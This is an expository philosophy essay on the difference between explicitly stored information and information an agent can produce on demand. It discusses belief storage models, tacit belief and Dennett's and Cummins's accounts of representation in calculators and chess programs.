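# Stored information and information an agent can produce when needed

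## What is the difference between storing a fact and being able to produce it?

A stored fact is one that a person holds in advance in some lasting form, while a fact she can produce is one she can put to use quickly when she needs it. People can use far more information than they have ever memorised, and they have memorised a good deal that they cannot recall when they want it. Philosophers study this mismatch in epistemology (the study of knowledge and belief) and in the philosophy of mind. The same information is usually both stored and available for use, so it is easy to assume that the two are the same thing.

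### Jennifer's bookshop

*Sentences, Belief and Logical Omniscience, or What Does Deduction Tell Us?* (Parikh, 2008) illustrates the contrast with a bookseller called Jennifer. A customer asks for *Hamlet*, and Jennifer sells him the copy on her shelf. Now suppose the customer wants Shakespeare's four great tragedies as a set. Jennifer doesn't stock the set, but she has the four plays as separate volumes, so she puts them together and the customer is satisfied. Finally, suppose Jennifer has no printed books, only a CD containing the text, a printer and a binder. She can still fill the order by printing and binding the pages when it arrives.

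Saying that Jennifer "has" a book can mean either that the finished book is in the shop or that the shop can supply it. With *Hamlet* on the shelf, she plainly has it. With the four separate volumes, most customers would say that she has the tragedies, but a stocktaker looking for an item called "The Four Tragedies" would record none. With only the CD, the stocktaker would find no books, but Jennifer could serve the customer just as well, provided that the printer is fast.

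An agent can produce far more things than it has stored. Jennifer can make up fifteen different orders from four separate volumes: four single plays, six pairs, four groups of three and the full set. She doesn't have to box any of them in advance. If her CD holds thirty-seven plays, there are more than 137 billion possible selections. No shop could stock all of those, but Jennifer can put together any one of them when a customer orders it.

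The philosophers Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe access tables, which pair each situation of choice with the information an agent can use in it. They explain these tables with an analogy they credit to Parikh. Some book buyers care only that their books ship quickly, not whether the books come from a pre-stocked warehouse or are printed on demand. Elga and Rayo suggest that a theorist who wants to explain what someone does may be in a similar position. She may care only whether the person can quickly deploy a piece of information when it is required, not whether the person had represented it beforehand. They add that the philosopher Hartry Field made a similar point in 1978.

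This claim is about what certain inquirers need, so it is no reason to think that the warehouse and the press are the same. Other people have good reason to tell them apart. Jennifer's insurer would want to know whether a fire would destroy a thousand books or one CD, and a psychologist who studies memory is in much the same position.

The comparison is also imperfect because Jennifer's CD already contains every word of *Hamlet*, and her printer only turns the text from one form into another. Someone who says that 232,345,456 is even has usually never seen that number before and has nothing about it in memory. She has to derive the answer, which is a bigger step than printing stored text. The set of tragedies is a closer match, since it did not exist in any form until Jennifer assembled it, but every part of it was already on the shelf.

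### Belief, proposition, representation, disposition

Philosophers use the word *belief* for the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be true. The word does not imply that she has doubts, as it often does in ordinary English, or that she is thinking about the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives examples such as the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk.

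A person believes a *proposition*, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so a monolingual German and a monolingual American can believe the same thing. People can also take different attitudes to one proposition. One person may believe that it will rain, while another hopes so and a third doubts it. A belief is true just when things are as the believer takes them to be. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, the belief that the earth moves is true if and only if the earth moves.

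A *mental representation* is something in the mind that stands for how things are, as a line on a map stands for a road. It corresponds to the book on Jennifer's shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then stops thinking about it. Several days later, while watching a video about molluscs with a ten-year-old daughter, Kai remembers the fact without trying to and tells her. On the usual view, a representation of the fact stayed in Kai's memory in the meantime, and its return helps explain why Kai spoke. Some philosophers go further and hold that a set of mental sentences in memory determines everything a person believes, which is called the sentence storage model.

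An agent has *explicitly stored* a piece of information when, before any need for it arises, she has an item in her mind with exactly that information as its content. For example, someone who has stored the rule that a whole number is even when its last digit is even may not have explicitly stored the fact that 232,345,456 is even. The rule covers that number, but its content is a general truth about last digits and doesn't mention the number.

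A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act or respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water even while it sits dry in a cupboard. The encyclopedia also gives the example of Corina, who runs a six-minute mile. This can be true of her while she is asleep, but only if there are some conditions in which she would actually run one.

An agent has stored a fact if it already has a representation of that fact. Being able to produce the fact is a disposition, and the same disposition can have different causes. For example, two children might both answer "144" as soon as they hear "12 times 12", one because she has memorized the multiplication table and the other because she quickly adds 120 and 24. Both can produce the answer, but only the first has it stored in memory.

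The contrast between occurrent and standing beliefs is easily confused with the one between storing and producing. Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous, though he seldom thinks about it. Philosophers call his belief *occurrent* while he is thinking it and *standing*, or "dispositional", the rest of the time. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* explains this with a common "warehouse model of memory and belief". Harry has the standing belief because a representation with that content is in storage, and the belief becomes occurrent when he retrieves the representation to reason or plan with. This simple version of the model covers the facts that Harry has stored and can retrieve, but leaves aside those that he could work out on the spot.

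Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief* that some standing beliefs are easier to access than others, and that different prompts bring them back differently. They also describe what researchers call *tacit* belief. You have presumably never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, but you would have agreed that he was not if someone had said so. If that counts as believing it, the belief was neither occurrent nor standing, but you could easily have derived it from your other beliefs.

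Some philosophers also use "dispositional" for tacit beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this invites confusion. Whether a person is thinking of something now is a separate question from whether she has it in memory at all. Harry formed his opinion of plaid ties and has kept it, while hardly anyone has ever formed an opinion on the McDonald presidency.

### Two distinctions and four cases

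Whether a person has explicitly stored a piece of information is a separate question from whether it is *accessible* to her. Elga and Rayo call information accessible when it is immediately available, and they stress that it can be accessible for some purposes and not for others. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Quickly usable | Not quickly usable |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored in advance** | One's own name | The name of an old classmate that will not come |
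| **Not stored in advance** | 232,345,456 is even | The prime factors of 75,563 (19, 41 and 97) |

One's own name is the book on the shelf. Someone asks for it and out it comes.

The classmate's name is also stored, but the person cannot retrieve it. The best evidence that it is stored is that she often recalls it later. She gives up, then remembers the name while washing the dishes, although nobody has told her in the meantime. Names are useful examples because they cannot be worked out from other facts. Nothing else she remembers about the boy in the third row implies that he was called Martin, so if she comes up with "Martin" unaided, and it is not just a lucky guess, she must have had the name stored all along.

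By contrast, the person can say whether 232,345,456 is even without having stored the answer. She looks at the final 6, applies the rule about last digits and says "even" within about a second. The rule works because the number is a multiple of 10 plus 6, and both parts are even, though many people use the rule without having thought about why it works. She clearly had not stored the answer, since she would have done equally well with any of the 900 million nine-digit numbers. She had stored a short rule, a list of five even digits and the ability to read numerals. Her answer was *produced on demand*, which means that she had not stored it as such but worked it out from other stored material when she needed it.

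The prime factors of 75,563 also follow from things that most adults know. One way to find them is to try the primes in order. The numbers 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 all leave a remainder, but 19 divides it exactly, giving 3,977. None of 19, 23, 29, 31 and 37 divides 3,977, but 41 does, giving 97, which is prime. Each step is easy, but there are so many that a person with pencil and paper will probably need several minutes. She has the knowledge and a reliable method, as she does with the even number, but they don't help her if she has to answer in five seconds.

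The classmate's name and the even number in the table show that storing a fact is different from being able to produce it. How quickly a person answers therefore doesn't prove whether she had the fact stored, since she may answer quickly without having stored it or stay silent for a long time even though she has.

The table makes things look tidier than they are. The line between its rows may be sharp, since a representation with a given content is either in memory or it isn't, at least on a simple view of what representations are. But the line between its columns is blurry because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, how swiftly someone can derive a thing is a matter of degree. For example, someone who knows the trick can work out in a few seconds that 75,563 is not divisible by 3, by adding up the digits to get 26 and seeing that 3 does not go into 26. That is slower than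 reading off a last digit and much faster than finding the factors, and the arithmetic provides no cutoff for what counts as quick.

In practice, how quickly someone must recall a fact usually depends on what they need it for. A woman who has forgotten a man's name has about two seconds to recall it if he is walking towards her at a school reunion with his hand out. If she has all evening to address an envelope to him, recalling it after ten minutes is soon enough.

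How quickly someone can produce an answer also depends on the question. If she is asked for the prime factors of 75,563, she faces a long search. If she is asked whether 19 × 41 × 97 makes 75,563, she needs only two multiplications, 19 × 41 = 779 and 779 × 97 = 75,563. The arithmetic behind both questions is the same, but she can answer the second much sooner. Strictly speaking, then, information is accessible only to a particular person, for a particular purpose, within the time that purpose allows.

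Which cell a fact belongs in depends on the person and can change over time. A reader who memorises 19, 41 and 97 has moved the factors of 75,563 into the cell with her own name, and if she neglects them for a year, they may well move to the cell with the classmate. A gifted mental calculator might find the factors so fast that they belong in the cell with the even number.

Theorists of belief have to decide whether a person who has never thought about the number 232,345,456 already believes that it is even. Theorists of rational choice have to decide whether a sensible decision should reflect everything the chooser has stored or only what she can retrieve in time. Theorists of skill face the same problem with a cyclist who steers correctly into every bend but wrongly explains how she does it. They have to decide whether she has the information about steering when she can use it to ride but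 not to explain.

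## Must a fact be stored before someone can believe it?

On the sentence storage model, someone who has never come across the number 232,345,456 does not yet believe that it is even, because she has no mental sentence with that content in memory. She will start to believe it about a second after somebody asks her whether it is even.

That claim is tolerable about a nine-digit number. It is harder to accept about the fact that one's fridge holds fewer than a hundred beers, and many philosophers who like the model have tried to avoid making it.

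### What the sentence storage model is for

The philosopher Stephen Stich sets out a version of the model in *A Content Theory of Belief*, in which believing something means having a sentence inscribed in one's brain that interacts with other mental states the way beliefs do. Perception adds such sentences, and an inference mechanism makes new ones out of old ones. Together with desires, these sentences lead to further desires and eventually to action. They may be in the person's own language or in an inner "language of thought" that all humans share.

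Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, gives the standard version of the view that a fact must be stored to be believed, and puts it in terms of memory. To believe that it will rain is to store, in the right way, a representation that means that it will rain. The way it is stored matters because someone who fears rain may have a representation with the same meaning as someone who expects it. The two people differ in the part the representation plays in their thinking.

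One attraction of the model is that a stored sentence could cause behaviour. A man who read last week that a farmer's dog bites, and who now takes the long way round, must have kept something from his reading. Kaye quotes Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the language of thought, who believed that computers show how a symbol's effects can correspond to its meaning. A computer reacts only to the physical form of its symbols, but a programmer can make its reactions sensible given what the symbols mean.

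Stored sentences can also combine. In *Is There Mental Representation?*, Harman gives the example of Ned, who wants Paul to be in Pittsburgh and believes that Paul will be there if Ned holds a conference there. Ned therefore comes to want to hold the conference. This explanation works only if Ned's belief has parts, as a sentence does, including an "if" and a clause that matches his original desire. Fodor made a related argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the ancient Chinese philosophers Mengzi and Gaozi. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, as we would expect if thoughts consist of parts that people can rearrange.

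Finally, a stored sentence can persist while its owner thinks about something else. Kai went for days without thinking about garden snails and did not have to learn about them again.

These are good reasons to think that people store something with parts, but weaker reasons to think that it is a sentence. Stich accepts that beliefs are complex inner states and that a concept like *water* appears in many of them, but he finds nothing in our everyday idea of belief that requires inner sentences. He also complains that talk of such sentences usually remains little more than a metaphor. Robert Stalnaker objects instead that a sentence can be stored in memory but be useless because the person cannot retrieve it.

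These reasons also do not show that every belief has its own stored item. The man's detour suggests that he stored something about the dog, but not that he also stored the fact that the dog is not a goldfish.

### The argument from number

Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, several philosophers who otherwise favoured stored representations, including Hartry Field, William Lycan and Mark Crimmins, noticed that people seem to believe more facts than they could store separately. Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) gives the example of Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She would agree to any of these if asked, and would be surprised to learn that it was false. But she can hardly have a separate sentence in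 her head for each.

Other examples don't need an endless series. Daniel Dennett pointed out that people believe zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, though few have ever thought about it. Harman observes that almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, though hardly anyone has a representation of that sum in mind, even unconsciously.

Three claims cannot all be true: that people believe indefinitely many things, that each belief needs its own stored sentence, and that memory is finite. Nobody wants to deny the third. Schwitzgebel has a version of the argument that works even if Cynthia has only finitely many beliefs. Her beliefs about the beer can differ in how they specify its location, price, brand, number, container and so on. Nine such features with ten options each give a billion closely related beliefs about the beer in one fridge. If she had stored even one in a hundred of them,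 she would have ten million sentences about it. The nine and the ten are only illustrative, but six features with five options each would still give more than 15,000 beliefs.

The claim that Cynthia believes all these things needs scrutiny. Her readiness to agree and her surprise show that the information is accessible to her. Someone who thinks that belief requires storage can accept this but deny that she believes the information yet. So a version of the argument without the word "belief" would help.

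In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque argues against John Searle, who claimed that a person could give perfect answers in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding any Chinese. Levesque replaces Chinese with an easier subject, addition. He imagines a person in a room who does not know how to add. People hand her a sheet of paper with twenty ten-digit numbers, and she has to hand back the sum.

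She has a book, Book A, with ten billion chapters. Each chapter has ten billion sections, each section has ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. She turns to the chapter for the first number on the sheet, then to the section for the second, and continues this way until the twentieth number leads her to the printed sum. She always gives the right answer without doing any addition.

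Book A would be too large to build. There are 10¹⁰ possibilities for each of the twenty numbers, so the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ answers. The more usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms makes the shortage worse. Leaving most of the answers out doesn't help. A book with 10²⁰ entries was about the limit of what anyone could build when Levesque wrote, and the chance of finding a random list of twenty numbers in it would be one in 10¹⁸⁰.

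Book B is a pamphlet containing a 100-entry table with the sums of all pairs of digits, and four short procedures. To add 7 to 058, for example, she looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15. She keeps the 5, looks up the 1 with the next digit, 5, and finds 06. She keeps the 6, looks up the 0 with the remaining digit, 0, and finds 00. The digits she has kept, with a 0 in front, make 065. The other procedures repeat this for all twenty digits in a column and carry what is left over to the next column. Anyone who memorises the pamphlet can find the sum of any of the 10²⁰⁰ lists, and Levesque says that she has thereby learned to add, whether or not she realises it.

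A general ability to add, then, cannot consist of stored answers alone. Whatever belief is, people work out most of the sums they can give when asked. They may still store some answers, since even Book B contains a hundred. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who can add believes all those sums before she works them out, and Levesque's count does not settle the question.

### A stored core and what follows from it

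The usual reply to the argument from number is that people store a core of beliefs and hold the others because they follow easily from the core. Suppose Cynthia has stored the sentence "There are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door." She can quickly infer that there are fewer than five bottles there, and fewer than six. If she also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer, she can infer that there is cheap beer in the refrigerator. A few stored sentences could support nearly everything she believes about her beer, and the rest of those beliefs would be tacit (also called *implicit*).

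Harman gives the clearest account of the idea. He calls a belief explicit if it is a real state of the person that can help cause her to act or to believe other things. She believes implicitly that 104 + 3 = 107 if her explicit beliefs obviously imply it and she can reach it from them "without any real thought." This account fits Harman's advice not to clutter the mind by storing trivial consequences. According to Kaye, Field also combined stored representations with dispositions to infer further ones. Dennett proposed an "extrapolator-deducer" that would derive beliefs that are not stored, although he did not think that beliefs were really sentences in the head. Lycan also took belief to involve stored representations, but according to Kaye he came to doubt that anyone had a workable account of tacit beliefs.

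"Implicit belief" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, a person implicitly believes everything that follows from what she explicitly stores, however hard it is to derive. Anyone who has learned basic arithmetic would then already believe that the prime factors of 75,563 are 19, 41 and 97. In the narrow sense, which Harman uses, she implicitly believes only what she can easily infer. She would believe that 232,345,456 is even, but not that 75,563 has those prime factors.

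Another way to defend the idea that beliefs are stored is to suppose that people store maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a map of the solar system represents at once that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and so on, without a separate sentence for each number. But maps contain too much information. A map of my town that shows the church, the station and the post office also fixes the angle between the two roads from the church to the others, and I may have no opinion about that angle.

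### Where the easy inferences stop

Schwitzgebel objects that a stored core would give people beliefs they do not seem to have. If you know the trick of adding up digits, you can quickly see that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Schwitzgebel thinks you didn't believe this before you added up the digits, unless you are in the habit of thinking about such things.

A defender could reply that adding up digits takes a little real thought, so this case falls just outside the narrow sense. That seems fair, but the reply depends heavily on how easy an inference has to be, and nobody has a principled place to draw the line. The lack of a sharp line doesn't by itself refute the view, since "tall" has no sharp line either and still correctly describes some people.

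Contradictions look like a more serious problem. Suppose Cynthia has stored "The party is on Friday" and, from an older message, "The party is not on Friday." The first sentence implies that either the party is on Friday or the moon is a cheese. Together with the second sentence, this implies that the moon is a cheese. Cynthia could reach any other conclusion in the same two short steps. Schwitzgebel argues that if being able to derive something quickly were enough for believing it, anyone who had stored a contradiction would arguably believe everything.

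I think Harman's wording gives the defender a reply, because he asks what the person herself can easily infer from her explicit beliefs. Nobody infers a view about the moon from confused beliefs about a party. But then implicit belief depends on which inferences people are inclined to make, so a theorist needs psychology as well as logic to say what anyone believes.

Kaye raises a problem that seems harder to me. People often form new beliefs by inference, and a defender of the stored core has to distinguish these from implicit beliefs they had all along. If Kaye arrives home, sees his wife's coat and concludes that she is in, he has learned something. If somebody tells him, "If I'm a conservative then pigs can fly", he uses the fact that pigs can't fly to understand the remark, without learning anything about pigs. He makes both inferences quickly and mostly without being aware of them,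 so we can't distinguish the two cases by speed or consciousness.

Someone can lack a belief even when they need no new evidence to form it, as another of Kaye's examples suggests. A scientist has never thought of a certain theory, although it explains her data and fits well with everything else she accepts. When a colleague suggests it, she says at once that it must be true and wonders why she never thought of it. She has no new data, and she accepts the theory as fast as anyone accepts that pigs can't fly, but she surely didn't believe it that morning. Her case doesn't fit the suggestion that the two earlier cases differ because the man needed fresh evidence, the coat, to conclude that his wife was at home, but already knew enough to conclude that pigs can't fly.

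Recognising an answer is often much easier than finding one, as with the factors of 75,563. The scientist could see that the theory was right once she heard it, but could not have come up with it unaided. A defender of the stored core might therefore say that people believe a conclusion only if they could reach it without a hint. That would rule out the scientist's theory, but it might also rule out the belief that zebras don't wear overcoats, since most people would never have thought of it if Dennett hadn't mentioned it.

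Kaye argues that we can't distinguish implicit beliefs from new ones by supposing that the mind has a separate process for each. Even if psychologists discovered twenty-three different processes of inference, they would already need to know the difference to decide which processes bring out implicit beliefs and which form new ones.

### Beliefs that do not follow from the core

The narrow sense of implicit belief can also leave out too much. If a woman is asked whether she has an opinion on whether the number of stars in the galaxy is even, she will say straight away that she doesn't. She seems to have already believed that she had no opinion, in the same way that she already believed that zebras don't wear overcoats, so a defender of the stored core should be able to explain both beliefs.

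But she can't have deduced it from her core beliefs. She could have a twin who shares all of them but also has a superstitious conviction that the number of stars is even. Adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid, so if the woman could deduce "I have no opinion about this" from her core beliefs, her twin could too. The twin would be wrong even if all the beliefs they share were true, and a valid deduction can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

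She presumably looks for an opinion and finds none. She had not stored the result of that search, and it isn't part of what any stored sentence means. A defender could extend the definition to cover whatever a person can quickly find out by consulting her memory. This is a sensible change, but it gives up the idea that implicit beliefs are always consequences of the contents of explicit ones.

Dennett and Fodor both discussed a more awkward example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Programmers give a chess computer many specific strategies, so it nearly always tries to get its queen out early. They never wrote "get the queen out early" into the program, and nobody could quickly derive that rule from what they did write. Few people would say that the computer believes it should bring out its queen. But a person might have a set of small habits that add up to treating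 strangers as dangerous, without any stored sentence to that effect or any that easily implies it. If we say she believes strangers are dangerous, we are going by the pattern in her behaviour, and it is then not obvious why we should look for stored sentences in the other cases.

### Audi on being ready to believe

Robert Audi distinguishes between having a belief and being disposed to form one, and he thinks that many supposed implicit beliefs are only dispositions to form beliefs.

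Kaye takes from Lycan the example of a man telling an exciting story at dinner, waving his arms and talking too loudly. If it crossed his mind that he was talking too loudly, he would see at once that it was true, but it hasn't crossed his mind. He is ready to believe that he is too loud, but he does not believe it yet. Lycan also imagines a population with the same sort of readiness, people who hate to be undecided and make a snap judgement about anything that comes up. They will have an opinion on any question you put to them, but it would be odd to say that they already have all of those opinions.

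Audi also asks when he is supposed to have acquired these extra beliefs. He had never seen, inferred or read that the sun is more than 100.542 miles away before he thought of it as an example, so it is hard to say how he could have come to believe it.

Audi's view would protect the sentence storage model from the argument from number. Cynthia would store a modest number of beliefs about her beer and be ready to form any of a billion others. But, as Kaye points out, we would have to withdraw many ordinary remarks about what people believe. He had never considered that 10,013 is the next number after 10,012, but he would still like to say that he knew it. He had no opinion, however, about whether 78 × 67 = 5,226 until he did the multiplication. On Audi's view, Kaye believed neither fact beforehand.

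It is also unclear which beliefs would be left in storage. Kaye suspects that when philosophers say a belief isn't stored, they usually go by whether anyone has ever consciously thought about it. That is a poor guide. People turn doorknobs because they believe that this opens doors, though they may not have thought so in words since childhood, if ever. A man walks round a table because he believes it is there, without telling himself so. If these aren't beliefs, we lose some of our best everyday explanations of what people do. A defender of storage can plausibly answer that perception and habit put many things into memory without our noticing, but then nobody can tell by reflection which beliefs are stored.

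I find the example of the man at dinner convincing and the example of the sun less so. If the man believed he was talking too loudly, he would presumably lower his voice. He doesn't, so his behaviour already shows that he lacks the belief. Cynthia, however, acts in every way like someone who believes there are fewer than 100 beers in the fridge. If she invites two hundred people round, she will buy more beer first.

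### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The difference between Cynthia and the man at dinner suggests that belief depends on how people are disposed to act and think, regardless of what they have stored. Kaye accepts part of this view. For him, having a belief means being disposed to use a suitable representation in reasoning and making decisions. The person must be able to represent the fact when she needs it, but she need not have stored the representation in advance.

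Harman is inclined to believe in inner representations, but he considers how one could argue that no belief involves a representation with the matching content. If people can say "107" at once with no prior representation of that sum, perhaps all beliefs are like this. A person might not even form a representation in her head before answering, since the only one she produces might be the spoken answer. Harman replies that the best account anyone has of implicit beliefs treats them as implicit in explicit ones, which he thinks is a weak sort of reason to accept that there are explicit beliefs.

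In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) says that to believe that there is beer in the fridge is simply to be disposed to act and react as someone with that belief characteristically does. If Cynthia has this belief, she will go to the fridge when she wants a beer and feel surprised to find none there. An earlier paper, *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, also includes dispositions to think in certain ways, such as concluding that she need not stop at the shop. On his account, whether she has the belief doesn't depend on what inside her produces these responses.

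Older dispositional accounts mentioned only outward behaviour, which led to two objections. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep off rain, so the account of one belief had to mention others. And a Muscovite who disapproved of Stalin's purges in 1937 might have done nothing to show it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry explains that newer accounts like Schwitzgebel's avoid these objections by including other beliefs and desires, as well as private feelings and thoughts. It also counts Audi's early work among the newer accounts. There is no conflict in this, because a disposition to behave as if one were talking too loudly is different from a disposition to start believing that one is.

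Schwitzgebel also argues that the division between core and tacit beliefs is a fiction that only the storage model requires. On that model, either Cynthia has stored the fact that there is beer in the fridge and can derive the fact about Lucky Lager, or the reverse, or she has stored both or neither. He knows of no evidence that beliefs divide sharply in this way, and he doubts psychologists could detect the difference by timing her answers, because so many other things affect how quickly people respond.

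This is persuasive for beer, where each fact leads easily to the others, but much less so for names like Martin's, where unaided recall is good evidence that a person stored one particular fact. Some defenders of the storage model go further and argue that explaining the results of experimental psychology requires stored beliefs.

Some philosophers object too. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue against Schwitzgebel's revisions of the older accounts. They also discuss his claim that his own account can better deal with people who neither quite believe something nor quite fail to believe it. Another worry is that "Cynthia went to the fridge because she was disposed to go to the fridge" explains very little. Schwitzgebel can agree that something inside her explains why she has the disposition. He denies only that it has to be a sentence that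 matches the belief.

### What four views imply about 232,345,456

Suppose a woman knows that a whole number is even if its last digit is even, but has never encountered the number 232,345,456. A friend is about to ask her whether it is even.

Suppose someone has not stored a fact but would quickly affirm it if asked. If only stored sentences are beliefs, she does not yet believe it. Audi can agree and add that she is disposed to believe it, which explains why she would answer so quickly.

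If whatever follows easily from the stored core also counts as believed, she already believes that the number is even, because she remembers the rule and needs only to read the final 6. By the same reasoning, she believes of each of the 450 million even nine-digit numbers that it is even.

On Kaye's account, she probably believes it too. If she had to divide 232,345,456 coins equally between two people, she would form the thought that the number was even and use it straight away. Kaye does not require that thought to have been stored already.

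Schwitzgebel's account gives a less definite answer. The woman fits much of the profile of a believer, since she will say "even" as soon as she looks and will be surprised if a calculator shows a remainder. But she has to look, and he denies that people believe 112 is not divisible by 3 before they add up its digits. Checking the last digit is easier than adding three, so she may be an in-between case, in which no hidden fact about her memory would settle whether she believes the number is even.

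The friend asks, she says "even", and a minute later she has forgotten the number. If only stored sentences are beliefs, she gained the belief that the number is even and then lost it. If easy consequences of stored sentences also count, she believed it before the question and still does, because she still has the rule.

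## What makes stored information explicit?

The sentence storage model needs to explain what it means for a sentence to be stored. The question seems easy for someone who has learned a line of poetry by heart. It is harder for a pocket calculator, which always answers 15 to 7 + 8. Something in the calculator must produce that answer, but it may not be a stored fact about 7 and 8. It is also unclear whether someone who saved a letter in an encrypted file still has the letter after losing the key.

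### Explicit, implicit and tacit

In *Styles of Mental Representation*, an essay from the early 1980s, Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. His definition of explicit representation, quoted in Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000), has three conditions. First, a physically structured object, such as a formula, must be present in a part of the system where the system can use it. Second, the object must have a meaning under some scheme of interpretation. Third, the system must have a mechanism for reading it. A shopping list taped inside a calculator's case has a structure and a meaning, but it fails the third condition because the calculator has no mechanism for reading it.

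An explicit representation can be a word or a picture as well as a sentence. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the word "cat" and a drawing of a cat riding a bicycle as examples.

A system *implicitly* represents whatever its explicit representations logically imply. In Spitzer's example, a system that explicitly represents "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents "Eeyore has ears", even if the question has never come up. This matches the broad sense of implicit belief.

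Logical implication alone doesn't explain what people do. Dennett imagined four people who have each stored different information about a murder in Trafalgar Square. Each person's information implies the same proposition, and all four would give the same answer to a question about it. Chandler replies that they answer alike because each can derive the proposition when asked. If one of them couldn't derive it, his stored information would still imply it, but that wouldn't help anyone predict his answer.

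Dennett's example of *tacit* representation is the pocket calculator. When someone enters 2 + 2, it displays 4 without looking up the sum, and it has no rules of arithmetic in memory to consult. It explicitly represents only the question, the answer and some interim results. Its engineers arranged the circuits to turn questions into correct answers. A calculator that looked up each sum in a table, like Levesque's Book A, would give the same answers using explicit entries. Spitzer generalises from this example that a tacit representation is whatever gives a system a disposition without the system consulting it.

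Dennett admitted that he had explained "tacit" mainly by pointing to examples, and the word could easily cover too much. For example, planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but they surely don't represent them. Spitzer borrows a test from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who counts something as a representation only if it carries information and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire, but that isn't its function, so it fails the test, as do planets. Spitzer thinks the calculator's circuits pass because engineers designed them to carry information about how to do arithmetic.

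It is debatable whether a calculator's circuits represent arithmetic just because they are designed to do it well. A kite maker shapes a kite so that it will fly, and we could equally say that its shape carries information about how to fly. Anyone who thinks the calculator represents arithmetic but the kite doesn't represent aerodynamics needs to explain the difference.

### The chess program

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain about a competing program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, even though the program had no explicit representation that it should bring its queen out early.

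The story doesn't include enough detail to determine what the program did have. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes several ways a chess program could come to play like this, and first sets aside an uninteresting one. The programmers might have written a rule to bring out the highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, without mentioning the queen. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, the machine will construct the goal "deploy the queen" while it runs. It then has an explicit representation that nobody wrote, so reading the code is not enough to find out what a machine explicitly represents.

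Cummins is interested in machines that never form this goal. He calls information *inexplicit* when a system has it without having any symbol structure with that content, and he allows that the information may be false.

A program can have information because of the point it has reached in its instructions. Suppose a program for finding faults in electrical circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction "Check the capacitors," it has the information that the power supply is OK, even if it hasn't recorded this anywhere in memory. Cummins calls such information *control-implicit* because it is implicit in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its instructions. He thinks almost every computer program has some.

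The program can do very little with this information. It goes ahead with the capacitors, which is sensible only if the power supply works. But if another routine had to print a report on the power supply, it would have no record to read, and the programmer would have to add an instruction to create one. If the power supply failed just after the check, the program would still carry on with the capacitors, and its information would be false.

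The flow of control could also make a chess program bring its queen out early. Suppose the program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. This order should delay the queen's moves, but the programmers designed the scoring mainly for the middle and end of the game, so it favours aggressive moves, which are hard to make in the opening. Moves with the lesser pieces therefore keep scoring too low, and the program soon turns to the queen.

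Information can also lie partly in a system's surroundings. Cummins imagines giving a visitor directions from her house to his: two lefts and a right, then opposite the blue Chevy station wagon. If she follows them and arrives at the bus depot, she can fairly complain that he gave her the wrong information. Yet she can't deduce from the directions where he lives, even though she knows her starting point. If he also gives her directions to Paul's house, she can't tell whether he and Paul live in the same place unless she follows both sets of directions or traces them on a detailed map.

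Cummins calls this *domain-implicit* information. The directions lead to his house only because the streets are laid out as they are and the car is in its usual place. In the chess version, the program has mediocre tactics for controlling the centre. Strong opponents exploit these in similar ways each time, until only the queen can protect the program's knights. If anyone has aimed at an early queen, it is the opponent, not the programmer or the machine.

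A machine may also follow a rule that it doesn't represent. Cummins describes FIXIT, an imaginary program that diagnoses faults in appliances. When an appliance won't start, most people remember that unplugged appliances don't work and infer that they should check the plug, but an expert just checks it. A programmer could give FIXIT the expert's habit by storing the rule "If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in" in memory that FIXIT can read, or by making the rule one of the instructions that FIXIT runs. In the second case, FIXIT would check plugs just as reliably but would have no representation of the rule.

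A programmer could write an instruction to deploy the queen early in a chess game, presumably believing that this is good chess. Cummins denies that the machine believes it, because the machine can't use the rule as a premise in reasoning or assess the evidence for it. Similarly, nobody supposes that a rubber band knows a rule about stretching because it stretches when pulled. The machine does, however, represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds a record of them and reasons from that record.

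Whether an item is explicit depends on which system we are asking about. The instruction about the queen is written out in a file on the computer's disk, but Cummins argues that the chess program doesn't read that file. The interpreter, a separate system that runs the program, reads it.

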